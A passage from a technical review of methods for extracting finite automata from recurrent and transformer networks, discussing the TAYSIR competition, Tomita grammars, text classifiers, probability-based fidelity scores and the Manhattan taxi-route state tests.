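The error rates come from the organisers' results. The winners' report gives figures that look a hundred times lower, because it adds a per cent sign to numbers the organisers list as fractions. For network 1, it prints "0.075%" where the organisers have 0.0750, or 7.5 per cent. For network 6, it prints "0.0002%" where they have 0.00002, or 0.002 per cent.

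### Perfect scores that leave questions open

Network 3 is a two-layer GRU with 512 units per layer. A nine-state DFA agrees with it on all 100,000 test strings, as does the second team's ten-state DFA. On networks 2 and 5, the two teams' DFAs also matched the network on every test string but differed in size by one state. The teams may have counted states differently, or the DFAs may disagree on strings outside the test set. Building the product automaton of each pair would show whether the two DFAs accept the same language.

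When Muškardin and colleagues tested network 2 more thoroughly, they extracted a DFA with ten states instead of eight. If both DFAs are minimal, they accept different languages and must disagree on some string of at most 8 + 10 − 2 = 16 symbols. *MLRegTest* strings have at least 20 symbols, so the test set could not contain a string that short. Networks 2 and 4 were also trained on the same language, and both teams needed only five states for network 4. The additional states for network 2 are therefore probably quirks of that network.

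On network 6, the winners found an 18-state DFA that disagreed with the network on two of the 100,000 test strings. A stronger search then found many counterexamples, and the DFA grew substantially. The winners suspect that the network learned a regular language but deviates from it on some strings.

The second team got an even better score on network 6 with a two-state DFA. L* needed only 129 labels to build it, one for the empty string, 64 for the single letters and 64 for two-letter strings. The DFA then passed its only check on random strings. It can't be the target automaton, because the network mislabels about 300 of the test strings and the DFA copies all or nearly all of those mistakes. It describes the network very well on strings like those in the test set, but the winners' counterexamples show that it would do worse on other strings.

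### Thousands of states for a regular language

Both teams did badly on network 1. A 200-state DFA had an error rate of about 12 per cent, and Muškardin and colleagues lowered it only to 7.5 per cent by using 7,708 states, nearly 40 times as many.

The larger DFA agreed with the network on all 10,000 validation strings, but the winners had used those strings to search for counterexamples and had corrected the DFA wherever it disagreed with the network. If the strings had been a fresh sample, the DFA's disagreement rate would almost certainly be below 0.03 per cent. The second team's DFA had similar error rates on validation and test strings (7.1 and 8.4 per cent), so the two sets were probably not very different.

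The network's accuracy suggests that it approximates a regular language, although Muškardin and colleagues raise the possibility that it behaves like a context-free one. The target language's minimal DFA has at most 613 states, the largest size in *MLRegTest*, and the network agrees with it on 99.8 per cent of test strings. So a DFA with an error rate of about 0.2 per cent existed, but neither team found it. One possible reason is that both teams' algorithms begin with strings shorter than any the network saw in training, and the network's labels for these strings may be arbitrary.

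### Faithful copies of poor networks

On networks 9, 10 and 11, the winners' DFAs were much smaller than the second team's and matched the networks more closely. The teams' learning algorithms explain at least the difference in size.

The winners used Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm, which *Analysis, Evaluation and Improvement of Active Regular Inference Algorithms* (Garat, da Silva and Iturbide, 2024) explains in detail. The algorithm stores the DFA's states as the leaves of a tree. To find the state for a string, it appends the suffix at each branching point to the string, gets the network's label for the result, and uses that label to go left or right until it reaches a leaf. Each counterexample adds one leaf, so a team can stop after 200 rounds and have a complete DFA of about 200 states.

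L* must complete a table before it can propose a DFA. The second team ran it for 15 to 21 hours on each of these networks, and on network 11 it never reached its first equivalence check. The team therefore built a DFA from the unfinished table, sending every missing transition to a rejecting sink. Garat and colleagues, three members of that team, tested this approach on a known DFA with 50,000 states. After 15 minutes, the DFA built from the unfinished table was 88 per cent accurate, a level that ordinary L* did not reach in the experiment.

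A constant answer is a useful baseline for these error rates. It would disagree with network 9 on 7.3 per cent of test strings, with network 10 on 6.8 per cent and with network 11 on 29 per cent. Networks 9 and 10 therefore give almost every string the same label, and both mislabel more than a third of the strings. The second team's 18,300-state model of network 10 had an error rate only 1.6 percentage points lower than that of a constant answer.

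The winners' DFA for network 11, a protein classifier, disagreed with the network on only 40 of 4,774 test proteins. But the network classified only 59.8 per cent of them correctly, so the DFA's accuracy must be between about 59 and 61 per cent. Studying the DFA's 500 or so states would therefore show how a weak classifier behaves, but very little about enzymes.

Network 8 was the better classifier, at 73 per cent, but neither team found meaningful structure in it. The second team's DFAs got worse the longer L* ran, and it submitted a model that rejects every string. The winners' entry beat that model by a single test string. With only two networks, it could easily be chance that the better classifier was harder to extract from, but it fits the idea that a network is easier to copy when it has learned less.

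### Which networks the organisers left out

Eyraud and colleagues dropped any dataset on which no network performed satisfactorily, and any network that their own baseline already reproduced. The standard for satisfactory performance was rather loose and must have varied, since network 11 stayed in with an accuracy of 59.8 per cent. Because the networks were selected this way, matching six of the 11 almost perfectly does not establish a success rate for acceptor networks in general.

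The same selection makes the baseline look weak. The baseline clusters hidden states with k-means and finds the transitions by feeding the network each symbol from each cluster's centre. On networks 1 to 6 it disagreed with the network on 45 to 52 per cent of strings, which is about chance. But the organisers had already removed the networks on which it worked. Five of the 11 networks also read strings in both directions, so they have no single state to carry forward. The published pseudocode marks a cluster as accepting if the network accepts after one further symbol, so if the actual program did the same, many clusters had the wrong label. The gap between the baseline and the entries is therefore poor evidence that L* is better than clustering.

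The contest also provides little evidence about transformers. Track 1 had only one, network 7, which has a single block and represents each symbol with 12 numbers. The organisers chose it because it needed the least computation of the transformers with an error rate below 2 per cent.

### Next-symbol networks and later use

For Track 2, Muškardin and colleagues sorted the probabilities that a network gave to the validation strings and divided them into 10 to 200 intervals. They then learned an automaton in which each state outputs one interval, and used that interval's mean as the prediction. These automata had 55 to 1,412 states. The second team's had 4 to 218, and its four-state automaton came first on the software network. A small squared error may not show that such an automaton approximates the network well, because most strings have a tiny probability.

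In June 2023 the organisers released the networks, datasets, evaluation scripts and additional transformers on the competition's site, TAYSIR's *Transformers+RNN*, hoping researchers would use them as a common benchmark. The release includes the test sets, so the strings used to evaluate later results are no longer hidden.

Baumgartner and Verwer (2024), in *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries*, used the ten Track 2 networks to test a method that uses only the probabilities a network assigns to whole strings. On a laptop, it produced automata of 10 to 91 states, and nine of the ten runs took less than half an hour. On every network, its automaton was smaller than the winners' but had a higher error. Baumgartner and Verwer conclude that these small automata already model the languages well, but they compare them only with the winners' automata. By the organisers' figures, the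 Track 2 baseline had a lower error than the new method on six of the ten networks, and its error on the transformer was about a hundred times lower.

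## Real sequence data without a known automaton

Extraction is easy from networks trained on the Tomita grammars. The networks read only two symbols, the target languages are exactly regular and need at most five states, training usually reaches near-perfect accuracy, and the experimenter already knows the correct automaton. A network that classifies film reviews or news titles lacks these advantages. It reads thousands of different words, it may mislabel one text in five, and there may be no finite automaton that describes the task. Critics of the small benchmarks argue that their excellent scores depend on these advantages.

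*Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) reports that deterministic automata from earlier work on sentiment analysis had a fidelity of only about 70 per cent, even on training data, and attributes this to the limited expressiveness of such simple models.

Vocabulary size alone is a serious obstacle for L*, which needs every transition before it can propose a DFA. A 40-state DFA over the 20,317 words of one news dataset has about 813,000 transitions, and most of the strings L* would need labeled are word sequences that nobody writes.

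### What a known answer is worth

Wang and colleagues defend using the Tomita grammars in their comparative study because the correct DFAs are known, whereas real data may not have a correct DFA. They think that not knowing whether one exists could affect any conclusion about whether extraction works reliably.

A known target helps trace a failure to its source. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) describes extraction from transformers trained to report the state of a known machine after each symbol. When the extraction returned the target, any remaining errors had to come from the transformer. When a transformer did not generalise to longer strings, the extraction ran out of time and returned a large automaton. In the extended version of their work on L*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2024) likewise take a large DFA for a simple target as a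 sign that the network has not learned the intended rule. Someone who doesn't know whether a small DFA exists can't make that inference.

The defence is weaker for fidelity, which needs no target automaton because the network can label any string. On real data, however, the best fidelity a small automaton could reach is unknown. A network that has learned grammar 4 perfectly can be copied exactly by a four-state DFA, so a fidelity of 78 per cent would mean the extraction had failed. For a review classifier, 78 per cent might be close to the best that any small DFA can do, or it might be poor.

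So the defence is a good reason to start with small languages, but not to test only on them. In 2025, Slimi and colleagues presented an algorithm for networks with very large or infinite alphabets, but the first test they describe is still a comparison on the two-symbol Tomita grammars.

### Two states for a film review

Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, trained four kinds of recurrent network, each with three layers of ten hidden units, on 2,000 IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative. They extracted automata with k-means, trying 2 to 20 clusters, and got the best results with two. The table gives averages over five networks of each kind. The minimal gated unit (MGU) is a recurrent unit with a single gate.

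| Network | Network's accuracy | Automaton's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGU | 81.8% | 70.1% | 74.9% |
| GRU | 81.1% | 66.2% | 72.1% |
| LSTM | 72.0% | 66.9% | 75.1% |
| Simple recurrent | 64.7% | 60.4% | 72.9% |

A second clustering method, which also used each word's position in its review, raised the accuracy of the automata extracted from the MGU networks to 74.0 per cent and their fidelity to 77.8 per cent. The human labels still matched the networks' outputs more often (81.8 per cent) than the automata did.

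These scores are also generous because Hou and Zhou built the automata from the same 200 test reviews they used to score them. They did this so that every word in those reviews would have a transition. A word that occurs only once gets whatever transition the network made at that point. The words that move one automaton to its accepting state include "wonderful" and "spectacular", but also the name "Hongsheng", and the words listed for a rejecting state include "Ward". The transitions for such names probably reflect individual reviews, and a new review would contain many words with no transition.

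In a two-state automaton, each word can do only one of four things: leave the state unchanged, send both states to "accept", send both to "reject", or swap them. If no word swaps the states, the last non-neutral word decides the label, so a review with ten words of praise followed by "boring" would be labeled negative. A keyword counter, which subtracts negative words from positive ones, would count all eleven words, so it would be a natural baseline. Hou and Zhou compare their automata with the networks and the true labels, but not with a keyword counter.

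Their tests on artificial data show why a known target is useful. One task was to reject strings containing 000, as in grammar 4, for which four states are enough. Automata extracted from MGU networks needed an average of 13.6 clusters to reach 70 per cent accuracy, and three of the five GRU networks never gave an automaton that accurate, even with 200 clusters. The networks hadn't learned the rule perfectly, but since four states are enough, the extracted automata could clearly have been better. The film reviews had no known automaton for comparison, so nobody could tell how much of the lost fidelity came from the extraction method.

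*AdaAX* (Hong, Segre and Wang, 2022) forms its clusters during extraction. Earlier methods divide the hidden space beforehand, which tends to give automata that are either inaccurate or too large to read. AdaAX starts from small sets of hidden vectors that particular word patterns produce and merges them step by step. The user decides how much fidelity to give up for a smaller automaton. Hong and colleagues report higher fidelity and much smaller automata than the baseline methods on both synthetic and real data.

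That is progress in extraction, but it doesn't answer the question about keywords. Hong (2023), in *Building interpretable machine learning models for sequential data*, suggests that such a diagram might reveal, for example, that the network labels a text positive if it begins with words like "wonderful" or "great food". A list of opening phrases could express the same rule without an automaton.

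State-regularised networks learn a fixed set of states during training, so they avoid clustering. Wang and colleagues (2022) test these networks on tasks including sentiment analysis and text categorisation. For text, they say that the learned states make the network's behaviour easier to interpret, which is a weaker claim than that a DFA can replace the network. They also point out that an LSTM can shift its memory from the regularised hidden state to its cell state, which has no fixed set of values. An automaton built from the hidden states alone would then omit that memory.

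### Scores for probabilities

Many networks output probabilities, either for labels or for the next symbol. Label agreement discards most of this output, so researchers compare the probabilities themselves. Suppose that after some prefix a network assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the next symbols a, b and c. Automaton X assigns 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and automaton Y assigns 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. Y agrees with the network on the most likely symbol and X does not, but X's probabilities are closer to the network's.

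| Score | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same most likely symbol as the network | no | yes |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.03 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.01 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Perplexity (best possible 2.57) | 2.63 | 4.28 |
| Ranking agreement | 0.95 | 1 |

The next-symbol error rate is how often the automaton's most likely next symbol differs from the actual one. When the rate is used to measure fidelity, the automaton's most likely symbol is compared with the network's instead.

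The Kullback–Leibler divergence adds P log₂(P/Q) over the symbols, where P is the network's probability and Q the automaton's. For X this is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5), since c adds nothing, or about 0.03. It is infinite if the automaton gives probability 0 to something the network considers possible. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average:

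JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(2P / (P + Q)) + ½ Σ Q log₂(2Q / (P + Q)).

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power −Σ P log₂ Q, where P is the network's probability and Q is the automaton's. It is lowest when the two are equal, but even then it is above 1 unless the network is certain, so the lowest possible value needs to be reported with it for comparison.

Ranking agreement, or normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), depends only on how the automaton orders the symbols. The symbol it ranks k-th contributes the network's probability for that symbol divided by log₂(k + 1). X ranks b first, so its sum is 0.4 + 0.5/1.585 + 0.1/2 = 0.765. The network's own order gives 0.802, so X scores 0.765/0.802 = 0.95. Y orders the symbols as the network does and scores 1, although its probabilities are far off.

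X is the better substitute for the network when someone needs its probabilities, for example to sample text, and Y is better when they use only its top choice. A study that reports only one of these scores therefore covers only one of these uses.

### Letters and lorries

*Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) replaced the DFA with a weighted automaton, whose transitions carry numbers. Like DeepDFA, the automaton multiplies a vector with one entry per state by a matrix for each symbol. The final vector gives the string's weight, which represents its probability here.

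Ayache and colleagues' method needs only the network's outputs. It builds a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix, and fills each cell with the probability that the network gives to the combined string. If the cells held accept or reject labels instead, the number of distinct rows in the full table would be the number of states in the minimal DFA, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem. For weighted automata, the corresponding number is the table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows. Ayache and colleagues computed a finite part of the table, with 300 to 1,400 prefixes and as many suffixes, and used a standard matrix decomposition to approximate it with a chosen rank of up to 100. This rank is the number of states in the extracted automaton.

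The method was tested on networks for 48 artificial problems and two real datasets. One contains 5,987 English verbs, spelled out letter by letter with 33 symbols. The other contains 20,000 strings of fuel readings from lorries, converted into 18 symbols. Both encodings avoid the vocabulary problem by keeping the alphabet small. On the lorry data, the automaton's perplexity rose and fell as the number of states grew, and a value of 1.35 was judged acceptable when the best possible was 1.25. On the verbs, ranking agreement improved as the table grew.

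The tables of results are complete for the artificial problems, and they show that automata can score well on perplexity but poorly on ranking agreement. On problem 34, the best automaton's perplexity was within 0.2 per cent of the network's, but the best ranking agreement was only 0.57. Of the 47 problems in the table of test-set results, 12 had a best ranking agreement below 0.8, and on eight of those the best perplexity was within 5 per cent of the network's.

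Negative weights are part of the explanation. A weighted automaton can give a string a negative weight, which cannot be a probability, so Ayache and colleagues replaced such weights with 10⁻³⁰. They did this for 41 per cent of the test strings on problem 34 and for more than 40 per cent on the lorry data at high ranks. Perplexity hardly changed because it weights each string by its probability, and they conclude that the network must have given these strings extremely low probabilities. A near-perfect perplexity can therefore depend on a little over half the test strings.

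To check fidelity beyond the original data, they scored each automaton on 2,000 strings sampled from the network as well as on held-out strings. On the real data, however, they compared the automata only with the network. A model that predicts each letter from the previous two would be a simple baseline for English verbs, and it might do well.

The automata are also harder to read than their number of states suggests. A weighted automaton with 25 states and 18 symbols has up to 25 × 25 × 18 = 11,250 transition weights, while a DFA with the same states and symbols has 25 × 18 = 450 transitions.

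### Forty states and twenty thousand words

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, kept the full vocabulary. They trained one LSTM to sort news titles into seven topics and another to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The networks classified 81 and 90 per cent of the test texts correctly, respectively. Wei and colleagues recorded each network's label probabilities after every word and grouped them into 40 clusters for the news titles and 20 for the comments. Each cluster became a state of a weighted automaton. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often each word moved the network from one cluster to another.

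Most of these counts are zero. The news data contain about 206,000 words, 20,317 of them distinct. If the k-th most common word is about 1/k times as frequent as the most common one, as is typical of natural language, the median word occurs only about twice, so at most two of its 40 rows of transition probabilities can contain any data. The table shows how fidelity depends on what the automaton does when it reads a word in a state where that word never occurred in the data.

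| Treatment of missing transitions | News titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Move to every state with equal probability | 60% | 86% |
| Imitate similar states or stay put | 80% | 91% |
| The same, with an extra chance of staying put after every word | 82% | 92% |
| The same, with extra altered sentences for counting | 84% | 94% |

The treatment in the third row, 30 per cent of the time, copies the word's behaviour in states with similar label probabilities, and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. It adds 20 points of fidelity on the news titles, so much of the final fidelity depends on how well Wei and colleagues guessed the transitions they could not observe. With either of the two simpler fillings, fidelity fell as they increased the number of clusters from 10 to 50. On the Tomita grammars, more clusters usually helped, because even a rare transition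 appears many times in the data.

On the news titles, giving the automaton an extra chance of staying in its current state after most words raised its label agreement with the network from 80 to 82 per cent, but worsened the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their probabilities from 0.10 to 0.13. Wei and colleagues treat label agreement as their main score. Their final automata had divergences of 0.12 on the news titles and 0.02 on the comments.

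A fidelity of 84 per cent doesn't determine the news automaton's accuracy. If the network is right on 81 per cent of titles and the automaton disagrees with it on 16 per cent, the automaton's accuracy could be anywhere from 65 to 97 per cent. For the toxic comments, the range is 84 to 96 per cent.

People also cannot read the news automaton as a diagram, because its 40 states and 20,317 words give 32.5 million possible transition weights. Wei and colleagues summarise these weights by computing how much each word shifts the label probabilities on average over all states. The most influential words for health were "disease", "crackers" and "cancer", and for sport "players", "lockout" and "rangers".

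That summary is a weighted keyword list, so it is unclear whether the states matter at all. Suppose a keyword classifier is right on 85 per cent of the toxic-comment test set, where the LSTM is right on 90 per cent. With two labels, they must agree on between 75 and 95 per cent of the comments, depending on how far their errors overlap, and would agree on 78 per cent if the errors were independent. The automaton agrees with the LSTM on 94 per cent, near the top of that range, so it probably matches the LSTM better than such a classifier would. But a fairer baseline would be a keyword classifier trained to imitate the LSTM's labels, since the automaton also learns from the LSTM's outputs. Wei and colleagues compare their automata only with versions that fill in missing transitions in simpler ways.

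They came closer to testing the automaton on new strings when they used it to fool the network. They replaced the most influential word in a test sentence with one that was close to it in standard word vectors but had different transitions in the automaton. The LSTM classified "exercise helps her age swimmingly" as health with 98.9 per cent confidence, but as sport with 92.7 per cent confidence when "sports" replaced "exercise". On the news titles, such replacements fooled the network 34 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for replacements chosen by word vectors alone. Under a looser limit on similarity, the rate was 44 per cent.

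The automaton had therefore captured some of how the network treats individual words. However, some of the listed word pairs are not synonyms. Replacing "Yemen" with "USA" can change the correct topic, and the network would then be right to change its answer. The experiment also does not measure fidelity, which would require checking whether the automaton changes its label on the altered sentences whenever the network does.

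### Logs with a few dozen actions

Some real sequences have small vocabularies, such as logs of the actions that AI agents take. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learns state machines from these logs rather than from a network's hidden states. On datasets with seven to nine types of action, the machines settled at 8 to 10 states after the first 5 to 10 per cent of the training data. The largest machine, for a telephone-support task with 42 tools, had 43 states. RPNI, a classical state-merging algorithm, produced 62,495 states on one large dataset and replayed the test logs much less well than the paper's method, with a fitness of 0.743 out of 1.

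So finite machines can describe some real sequences compactly. But replay fitness measures only whether a machine can follow the recorded actions. A one-state machine that allows every action at any time would have a perfect fitness of 1, so the score means little without a penalty for allowing too much. The paper also tracks a quantity labelled CE, presumably cross-entropy, which would penalize such a machine.

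### A known automaton with 21 million states

A benchmark can be large and still have a known automaton. The Manhattan experiment by Vafa and colleagues uses a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides but computed the routes themselves. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination and the turns in between, so the true state is the current intersection together with the destination. That makes 4,580² + 1, or about 21 million, accepting states, including one for finished routes.

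Their two tests of the trained transformers compare the continuations a network allows after two different routes. A network allows a continuation if it gives every turn in the continuation a probability above 1 per cent.

The compression test compares pairs of routes that lead to the same state. A pair scores 0 if the network allows some continuation after the first route that it doesn't allow after the second, and 1 otherwise. Compression precision is the average score.

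The distinction test uses two routes that lead to different states. Suppose the states are two intersections, and a driver can go north from both but then turn east only from the first. "North, east" is then one of the shortest continuations that separate the two states. Distinction recall is the share of these separating continuations that the network allows after the first route and rejects after the second. Distinction precision is the share of the network's own shortest separating continuations that separate the two states on the map.

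The table gives results for three sets of training routes. "Noisy" shortest paths come from a map with slightly altered distances, which imitates traffic, and random walks follow randomly chosen streets.

| Training routes | Valid next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
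| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The usual tests detected none of this. The networks predicted valid turns, and a linear classifier could identify the current intersection from their internal values at least 91 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a game to explain why next-step tests are easy to pass. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A model that always gives each column the same probability uses no information about the board. With 1,000 rows, its next move is still valid in more than 99 per cent of states because columns are rarely full, but its distinction recall is 0. Similarly, the one-state DFA scores well on grammar 1 by rejecting everything.

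The random-walk network fails in the opposite way. It separates different states almost perfectly but treats half of the pairs that lead to the same state as different. A tree with a new state for every string would do the same, like the 60,000-state automata that quantisation produced. The compression score of 0.50 may make the network look worse than it is, because a pair fails the test if a single continuation crosses the 1 per cent threshold after one route but not the other.

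The detour experiment suggests that the scores matter in practice. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones. With a 10 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 8 per cent for the network trained on shortest paths, and from 96 to 3 per cent for the one trained on noisy shortest paths. The random-walk network's share stayed at about 100 per cent, and was still 74 per cent when three turns in four were random.

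This gap is more likely due to which situations the training routes cover than to how many routes there are. Unlike shortest paths, random walks show what happens after a wrong turn. The random-walk network did train on the most routes (91 million), but the noisy-path network trained on 31 million, more than ten times the shortest-path network's 2.9 million, and scored no better overall than that network.

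Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A network trained on synthetic games did well on both state tests and one trained on championship games did badly, although the two looked similar on the older tests. They also gave language models from 2023 and 2024 a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a compression precision of only 0.21 and a distinction recall of 0.56. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

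### How far the charge holds

Besides being small, the benchmarks use training data unlike most real sequences. Networks for the Tomita grammars usually learn from random strings, or from a large share of all short strings, which visit every state and use every transition many times. These data resemble the random walks in Manhattan more than the shortest paths. Real sequences are selective, because people write sensible sentences and drivers take sensible routes. The Manhattan and Othello results suggest that selective data give networks a less orderly state structure, which should make automata harder to extract. The Tomita results therefore probably overstate how well extraction would work on networks trained on real data, even if the underlying rule were just as simple.

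The evidence from text supports the charge less directly. Fidelity fell from nearly 100 per cent on the small languages to about 75 per cent on film reviews and 84 per cent on news titles, but the methods, networks and tests all differ. The studies also lack the keyword baselines that would show whether the automata captured anything about word order. Vocabulary is the clearest single cause of the drop, since changing only how missing transitions were handled raised fidelity on the news titles from 26 to 80 per cent.

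Extraction does not always fail on real data. In TAYSIR, a DFA with about 500 states disagreed with a protein classifier on only 0.8 per cent of test proteins, although the classifier itself was poor.

Researchers could also combine real text with a known automaton by relabeling the news titles with a simple rule, such as "accept if a place name occurs and a word about money comes later". The minimal DFA has three states: no place name yet, a place name but no later money word, and accepted. The titles would still use 20,317 different words, most of them rare, in the order journalists wrote them. A keyword baseline that ignores order would misclassify titles that mention money only before the place name. Comparing the network and the extracted automaton with the three-state DFA would show whether a missed transition came from the extraction or the network.
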